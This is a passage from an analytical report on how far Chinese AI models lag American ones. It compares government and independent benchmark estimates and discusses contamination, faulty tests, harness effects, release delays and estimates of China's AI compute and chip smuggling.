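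It therefore helps to ask which unit someone means when they say the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasted it with an index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. Both charts show scores on the vertical axis, and the gap in scores can widen without the lag in months getting longer.

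The gap in months matters more for some purposes, such as estimating how long a hospital has to prepare before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones. The difference in ability is more relevant to a contest between the two countries' best systems.

### CAISI's evaluations since 2025

CAISI started reporting lags in months only after its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared the share of tasks each model solved. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

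CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, didn't state the gap in months either. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Its scores varied widely by subject. It outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

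| Model | CAISI published | What CAISI tested | American model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | General ability, security, cost, adoption | None given | None given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | General ability, censorship, adoption | None given | None given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General ability, cost | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
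| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General ability, hacking, security, safeguards | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall; Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking | About 6 months overall and 4 in hacking, counting from release dates |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | Hacking, safeguards | None given | None given |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives reason to doubt that China caught up by two months between April and June 2026, although the table seems to show this. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro took eight of the same tests, and their scores are within about two percentage points on seven of them. On the eighth, a hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December.

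A change in the tests probably explains some of the two months, and may explain much of it. The results for GLM-5.2 no longer include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weak points, and they add a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, so CAISI is measuring a different mix of abilities.

CAISI took several steps to compare GLM-5.2 fairly with American models. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that a refusal to help with hacking would not count as a lack of skill.

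### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, before publishing its weights. A week later, the American and British institutes published joint results on its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code, which lets an attacker take over a machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

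The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking into it takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network has no defenders and was built with a way through, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems but doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded one.

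The institutes placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's ability scale for hacking but did not estimate how many months it lags. They were probably right not to, because Kimi K3's score comes from ExploitBench alone. Its margin of error is therefore larger than those of the other models, whose scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

### UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months

UK AISI has its own estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, both happen to be Chinese. The institute looks for a closed model that did about as well on the same tasks and counts the months between the release dates, rather than using IRT.

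On 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could do to work that requires a decade of experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. The headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from these results. UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

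V4 Pro's result on the simulated network doesn't fit the range. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking even when it came out, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be longer than seven months. UK AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

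The British and American institutes both found that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of about four months. For V4 Pro, the British figure of five months on short tasks isn't directly comparable with CAISI's eight-month figure, which also covers mathematics, science and reasoning.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI has the longest record. Its index shows that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

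The lag moves around so much because it grows by a month every month that a country's best score stands still, until a single release cuts it again. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 on the index, just above the 144.0 scored by the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google had released four months earlier. Chinese progress on the index then paused, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V3.2 in December all scoring between 144.6 and 145.3. Meanwhile the best American score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

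Any one model's lag is also quite uncertain. Epoch's range for the July Qwen3 model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. The lower end is below o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, and the upper end is above Grok 4, released the same month as Qwen3. Taken at face value, the range allows for a lag of seven months or almost none. An average over several years is more reliable, but it can't show whether China has been catching up recently.

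Epoch AI also publishes a lag for open-weight models, which people sometimes confuse with the lag for China. It estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. These figures include open-weight models from any country, including America, and exclude Chinese models whose weights are private. The four-month figure also covers a much shorter period than the seven-month figure for China, so the two don't contradict each other.

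The gap in points is a useful check on the gap in months. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag would produce a gap of less than 5 points, but Epoch found a gap of 8. This may be partly because frontier scores rise in jumps. Whatever the reason, multiplying the months by the average pace doesn't give the gap in ability.

### The latest estimates

Kimi K3 briefly seemed to settle the debate over how far China was behind. On Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, it outscored Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 dates from April, so the lag on that index was about three months at most. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, saw this as the end of the "conventional wisdom"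 that China was six to eight months behind. His own report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

By late November the gap looked larger again. Artificial Analysis gave the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, 65 points and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change is due to new scoring rules, which slightly hurt the Chinese models. The article also cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Presumably, GLM-5.3 performs like an American model released six or seven months before Opus 5.5.

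ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December, likewise puts China six to seven months behind. It starts from Epoch's average, and its author would add about two months because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often wait longer to release their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the same month, says that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. At least two of these three recent figures trace back to Epoch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be.

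ChinaTalk describes an estimate by IFP that is based on compute instead of test scores. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, which leaves a lag of about six and a half months. This is close to the benchmark estimates, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and a somewhat different assumption about it would change the answer by months.

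Unlike a benchmark score, IFP's approach can also suggest what might happen if conditions change. Tom's Hardware mentions a possible nine-month lag if American companies block distillation. That figure is a forecast, and no tester has yet measured a lag that long for the newest Chinese models.

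## Why do different tests give different gaps?

In spring 2026, China's best AI models were two months, eight months, or 2.7% behind America's, depending on who tested them. Both figures in months are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the percentage is for another Chinese model.

The two-month gap comes from scores that DeepSeek published. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22 benchmarks. CAISI said that, by those scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro matched a model that was eight months old.

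DeepSeek claimed less than this reading of its scores, writing that V4 Pro's results on reasoning tests suggested it trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) found this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk's newsletter post *DeepSeek V4* said the gap "feels further" than DeepSeek admits. The developer's estimate and the US government's differ by two to five months, less than the headline figures imply.

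### What the 2.7% measures

The 2.7% figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concludes that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". It is based on Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model, Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating. V4 Pro had not yet come out, and DeepSeek's best model at the time was rated 1,424.

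A percentage makes little sense here because Arena's scale, like CAISI's, has an arbitrary zero point. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the gap would become 8.4% even though the models hadn't changed. Converting the points into votes is more useful. If Arena's scale works like the one in chess, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

That result shows what users like, but it is weaker evidence about difficult work, because two models can both satisfy someone who wants a recipe or a short program even if only one of them could rewrite a large piece of software. Developers can also tune a model to do well on the site. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that some developers can test variants privately and found that training on more Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena.

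Rankings based on votes can differ widely from results on harder tests. Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's vote-based coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In the joint British and American evaluation a week later, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

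### Where V4 Pro falls behind

CAISI's results for V4 Pro vary almost as widely. The model trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on GPQA-Diamond, but by more than 30 on PortBench and on the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2. A plausible explanation is that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on public tests, since the GPQA questions are public and the other two sets of tasks are held out.

But a small American model that CAISI also tested, GPT-5.4 mini, has almost the same profile:

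| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 81% |
| PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 71% |

V4 Pro's drop from SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public test, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini drops too. Both companies may have trained on it, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from middling ones. The widest gap in the table is also on a test that CAISI doesn't count as held out, a set of hacking challenges called CTF-Archive-Diamond.

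### Contamination

Contamination is still a serious problem. Models learn from internet text, which often includes the tasks and answers of popular benchmarks, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Verified is especially exposed because its 500 tasks are bugs that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects, and the fixes are online.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified from an older benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark for contamination. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to prompt three other models for whatever they could reproduce. GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its repair, including line numbers, when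 prompted with only the task's identification number.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up about 6% of the test, and V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by only 7 percentage points on the whole test, so memorization could create or hide a gap of that size. It is hard to say whether memorization favors American or Chinese models, because all three models in OpenAI's experiment were American. If developers in both countries have trained on the test to the same extent, both sets of scores are too high, but the gap between them may be roughly right. The comparison is misleading when one developer has removed test material from its training data more carefully than another.

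### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of 138 SWE-Bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

Most of the faults were in the automatic checks. In one task, the checks load a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name, so a model that repairs the program properly but calls its function something else will fail. Another task's instructions describe one bug, but its checks cover three.

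About 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score about 84%. The strongest models in CAISI's evaluation were already close to that, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. The faults also make contamination worse, because a model that remembers the original repair knows the function name that other models would have to guess.

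OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have checks that accept an incomplete repair.

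With that many broken tasks, a one-point gap between countries is not worth reporting. In DeepSeek's report, for example, two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, scored 58.6% and 58.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the best of the three American models scored 57.7%.

### Saturation

Even sound tasks stop being useful for telling models apart once most models can do them. The four models in CAISI's evaluation all scored between 93% and 96% on PUMaC 2024, a mathematics competition, although their overall ability scores range from 749 to 1260.

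Percentages also understate differences near the top of the scale. V4 Pro scored six points below GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond but gave two and a half times as many wrong answers.

Saturation, unlike contamination, nearly always makes the gap between models look smaller than it is. Reviews that rely on well-known older tests will therefore tend to find that China has caught up. Replacing the tests helps only for a while, because developers quickly raise their models' scores on whatever tests the field is using.

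### Who picks the tests

A developer sees its scores before choosing which to publish, so it can leave out poor ones. It may also have spent months improving its model on the same benchmarks. DeepSeek's 22 benchmarks include no hacking test and no abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI found V4 Pro weak in both areas. V4 Pro came top on three of the 22, including DeepSeek's own set of programming-contest problems, where it scored 3,206 rating points to GPT-5.4's 3,168.

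DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, though. V4 Pro scored 38% on Apex, a hard mathematics test, compared with 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it trailed Gemini by 18 points on a test of factual knowledge. Anyone who read the whole table rather than the summary chart could see that V4 Pro was behind in several areas.

CAISI's choice of benchmarks also affects the gap it measures. Only two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, appear on both its list and DeepSeek's. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, so hacking and abstract reasoning together make up two-fifths of the result. It doesn't test web research, long documents, office work or knowledge of Chinese, all of which DeepSeek covers. For example, V4 Pro scored 84% on a test of factual questions in Chinese, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4. Hacking deserves heavy weight in a national security assessment, but much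 less in a prediction of which model a Brazilian bank will buy.

### The harness

CAISI and DeepSeek ran two of the same tests, and comparing their scores shows the effect of the software around the model. GPQA-Diamond only requires an answer, and their scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 agree to within half a point.

SWE-Bench Verified requires a model to work through many steps with tools. DeepSeek reports nearly equal scores, 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. CAISI found 74% and 79% on the same tasks, which widens the American lead from 0.2 points to 5. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro in its own harness and allowed up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a generic harness and a fixed token budget. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, and thinks its instructions, harness and budget are the likely reasons. V4 Pro's drop is large enough that its CAISI score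 is about the same as the 73.6% it scored in DeepSeek's harness with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a more extreme case. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they fit. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had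 reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many people then compared scores from different setups. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the figures that spread were 99.9% for Astra, using the adapter, and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, using the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. A government could easily make this mistake when comparing countries, if it set an American company's published score, achieved in the company's own harness, against a Chinese model's score in a generic one.

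ARC Prize now plans to report both results, because the standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison and the adapter comes closer to what a developer can get out of its own model. A government worried about a rival's abilities should want the second kind of result for Chinese models as well, but that is harder to get. CAISI's staff can ask OpenAI how to run Astra, but for a Chinese model they mostly have to rely on what the developer has published.

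### Is CAISI a fair judge?

The Decoder suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. There are grounds for suspicion, since the Commerce Secretary had already used CAISI's previous DeepSeek evaluation to proclaim American dominance. The PortBench tasks are also secret, so nobody outside the centre can repeat its results.

CAISI's cost comparison is also limited because it includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. Against GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

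However, this is poor evidence of bias towards American companies. The price filter removed the expensive American models, which V4 Pro would have beaten on cost most easily, but V4 Pro was still cheaper on most benchmarks. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would have had little reason to publish that result.

CAISI defends its capability comparison by saying that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance. But a tester can commit in advance to benchmarks that it already expects to favour one side, and CAISI knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek lagged most in software engineering and hacking. It could answer this objection by publishing a dated list of benchmarks and weights before a model comes out, then keeping to that list for the next few models. CAISI's changes between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 suggest that keeping the list stable would be worthwhile.

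DeepSeek agrees with CAISI that V4 Pro trails the American frontier, and British tests of the model's hacking ability in effect support this too, so readers can accept the broad finding without trusting CAISI. The exact figure of eight months depends much more on CAISI's choices.

### Public tests or held-out tests

The House committee wants the State Department to use "independent, publicly available benchmarks". A sceptic in Beijing or in Congress can rerun a public test, but developers can train on it. If the tasks are held out, outsiders have to trust the tester about what the tasks are, whether they are sound and how it scored them. Engineers who audited SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro found faults because they could read the tasks. PortBench may have similar faults, but outsiders can't read its tasks to check.

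Outsiders can't always check a comparison, even when its tasks are public. ExploitBench is public, but for the Kimi K3 evaluation, CAISI and AI Security Institute staff tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off. A researcher with an ordinary account would get the safeguarded versions, which may refuse the tasks. The Chinese results are therefore easier for outsiders to repeat than the American ones.

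Held-out tasks can leak as well. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. Testing a closed model through its developer's servers means sending the questions to the developer, which could keep them unless an agreement forbids it. If PortBench leaks this way, American companies are likely to see it before Chinese ones.

### Custody, delayed release and joint testing

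One remedy is to give the tasks to an organisation that neither builds models nor works for a government. ARC Prize, a foundation, does something like this. It keeps the semi-private tasks, runs different companies' models on them, and publishes its testing code and policy. But "semi-private" means that a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. This arrangement also works better for puzzles than for dangerous subjects, because a foundation would need much stronger security to hold unpublished software flaws, and governments might not hand them over. China might also not regard an American foundation as neutral.

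Another option is to keep tasks secret while they are in use and publish them afterwards. This works particularly well for open-weight models. The V4 Pro files DeepSeek published in April 2026 can't have been trained on tasks that CAISI releases in 2027, so anyone who kept them could still check the model's 44% on PortBench. Closed models are harder to recheck because the company may have changed or withdrawn them by then. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, which would help readers judge the method, but they would need the tasks to repeat the test. Delayed release also requires evaluators to keep writing new tasks, with enough overlap between old and new ones to compare models from different years.

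Stanford HAI describes a stricter proposal by Cheng and colleagues (2025), modelled on professional exams. A community of testers would run models in a secure, supervised setting, refresh the questions continuously and delay publishing the results. OpenAI recommends simpler precautions, such as putting benchmarks behind passwords and marking the files with "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that developers can use to identify documents and leave them out of training data. Canary strings work only if developers exclude the marked files, and a government assessing a rival can't assume that the rival's developers will do so.

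Joint testing is the remedy governments have used for a Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI together tested Kimi K3 on a mix of public and private benchmarks. A partner can catch a badly configured model or a faulty task, and makes it harder for one government to skew the findings. This partnership does less to answer the charge of national bias, because Britain and the United States are close allies. A tester from a country that buys both American and Chinese AI would be more persuasive.

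None of these arrangements fits the committee's wording perfectly, but the State Department could satisfy it by using public benchmarks for the main comparison and reporting held-out results beside them. If the two sets of results disagree, the department would need to check how similarly capable American models did on the same tests before accusing a Chinese developer of training on the answers.

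## What can be known about systems a rival does not release?

Testers can examine only the models that a developer releases or hands over. A company may use a stronger model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it. An army has even less reason to reveal its systems. These unreleased systems may matter most, because their developers can use them for research or hacking without releasing them.

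American companies hold models back too, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so a comparison with China can misjudge both countries. In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. A Chinese analyst could read the proofs and conclude that the model was good at mathematics, but could not test its ability to hack or program. The manuscripts alone also don't show how many attempts failed.

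A stolen model would be especially hard to spot. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, told a House committee that hackers who copied an American model's weights could use the model immediately without paying to train it (*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, 2026). If they kept it secret, no test of Chinese releases would reveal it. His evidence that such thefts already happen is thin, since it consists of what industry insiders believe. The proven case he describes involved trade secrets, not a stolen model. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than two thousand pages of them, including information on how Google runs its AI data centres.

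### How release delays distort the lag

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it six months later, in July. A Chinese company finishes an equally good model in December and releases it two months later, in February. Anyone comparing release dates will report a lag of seven months. But the companies finished their models 11 months apart, so the reported lag is four months too short. In general,

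lag between finished models = lag between released models + (leader's delay − follower's delay).

With the delays swapped, the same seven months would shrink to three. If both companies wait equally long, the delays cancel out.

A change in how long companies wait to release finished models can also look like a change in capability. If American companies start waiting six months instead of two, and Chinese companies release as quickly as before, the measured Chinese lag falls by four months even though Chinese companies aren't building models any faster. This could well happen as American models become dangerous enough for companies to delay their release.

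Outsiders can only guess at the correction for release delays, because companies seldom say publicly when they finished a model. The finish date is also vague, because developers often keep training a model while they test it. ChinaTalk suggests a correction of about two months, which is as large as the difference between CAISI's estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

### What outsiders can learn about military AI

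When armies buy technology from outside suppliers, their procurement notices describe what they want. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 CSET study cited by Mahmood, found that China has aggressively sought AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting, including technology for detecting American naval forces on and under the sea.

A procurement notice is good evidence of what a military unit wanted and when, but poor evidence of what it got, because the supplier may have delivered late or the system may not have worked. Armed forces are also least likely to advertise their most sensitive purchases, so a lack of notices on a subject proves little.

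Wars and exports can provide better evidence, but it is easy to overstate. Mahmood told the committee that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons systems "powered by Chinese AI technology". The news reports he cites have headlines about Chinese firms' satellite intelligence on American forces. Such intelligence can help an attacker choose targets, but it is not a weapons system.

### Counting China's chips

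Chips are easier to count than secret models. Analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria puts China's total at about 2.8 million:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
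| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Indictments, press reports, simulation |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data-centre projects, tender documents, simulation |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

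A colleague estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and got nearly the same figure. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

The largest item in the table is also the most doubtful. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. ChinaTalk also thinks long-distance delays probably stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs. A reader reasonably objected to this in the comments, since the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre. The reader thought China's limits on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle.

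ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, excluding rented chips. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 1.9 million. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took much of its data on imports and Huawei from Epoch. As a separate check, another reader cited a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if they counted the faster 8-bit ones.

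### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It later used customs records to estimate where chips ended up rather than who owns them. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises that analysis, about 10% of AI compute has gone to China since 2022, including chips made there, and 72% has gone to the United States. ChinaTalk includes rented chips, and its total for China comes to 14% of its world figure of 20 million H100-equivalents.

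The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, counting chips by where they are located. IFP puts the advantage of leading American developers over Chinese ones higher, at 16-fold. National totals include chips that run shopping sites and banks, and they don't show how much compute any one developer can put into a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all of China.

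Beijing could partly make up for this by pooling chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a national network that China is building to share computing across public and private data centres, and Mahmood thinks the government might go further and force companies to combine their chips and researchers. An assessment that looked at each company separately would underestimate such a project. But the pooled chips would be of many types and at scattered sites, and many are already being used for other work.

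### How many chips Huawei can make

Production limits how many AI chips China could secretly add. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from how much memory it can get, since every AI chip needs memory and the fastest kind, high-bandwidth memory, is scarce in China. For 2026, it expects 750,000 chips with slower memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 newer chips with smuggled memory. The total of 1.5 million matches what The Wall Street Journal reported about Huawei's plans.

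Those chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output in the same year. Huawei's output is thus under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Huawei made only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to market figures that Chan cites, but doubling its output to account for other Chinese chipmakers would still leave China far behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produced in 2028, Epoch estimates that it would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

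These figures are based on the chips' rated performance. Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than their ratings suggest, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. Ratings can also understate a chip's usefulness. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts for little in H100-equivalents, but according to ChinaTalk it may be better than an H100 at running finished models because of its large memory bandwidth.

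### How analysts estimate smuggling

There is no public record of all smuggled chips, so analysts start from publicly reported cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. In one case, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, but the discrepancy doesn't prove it. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million of that equipment to China.

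Epoch then has to guess what share of the smuggling has come to light. Before any allowance for false allegations, the known cases imply a total of about 375,000 if that share is 80%, and 3 million if it is 10%. Epoch uses a central value of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

As a check, Epoch also estimates the same quantity from inside China by multiplying the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles. The estimate from known cases is about 530,000, and the estimate from sellers is about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of the AI compute in China.

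New evidence can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Smuggling may also show up in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

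### Data centres and training runs

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch used the coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images as part of its evidence that one building was operating.

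Plans are harder to verify. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to build a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. This information came from people familiar with the project, not from DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their count of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information.

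Nobody can tell from a satellite image which model a data centre is training, or whether it is training one at all. Analysts can estimate the compute behind a released model, though, using a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data.

Many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters, called active parameters, to process each token. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish in about two weeks.

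That is about half a percent of the compute in China, so a national total can't rule out a secret training run of this size, though it makes a secret run on the scale of the largest American ones much less likely. The rule also covers only the final run, and Mahmood says experiments consume most of the compute at many frontier developers. An unreleased model also has no published parameter count or token count to put into the formula.

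### Research papers and hiring

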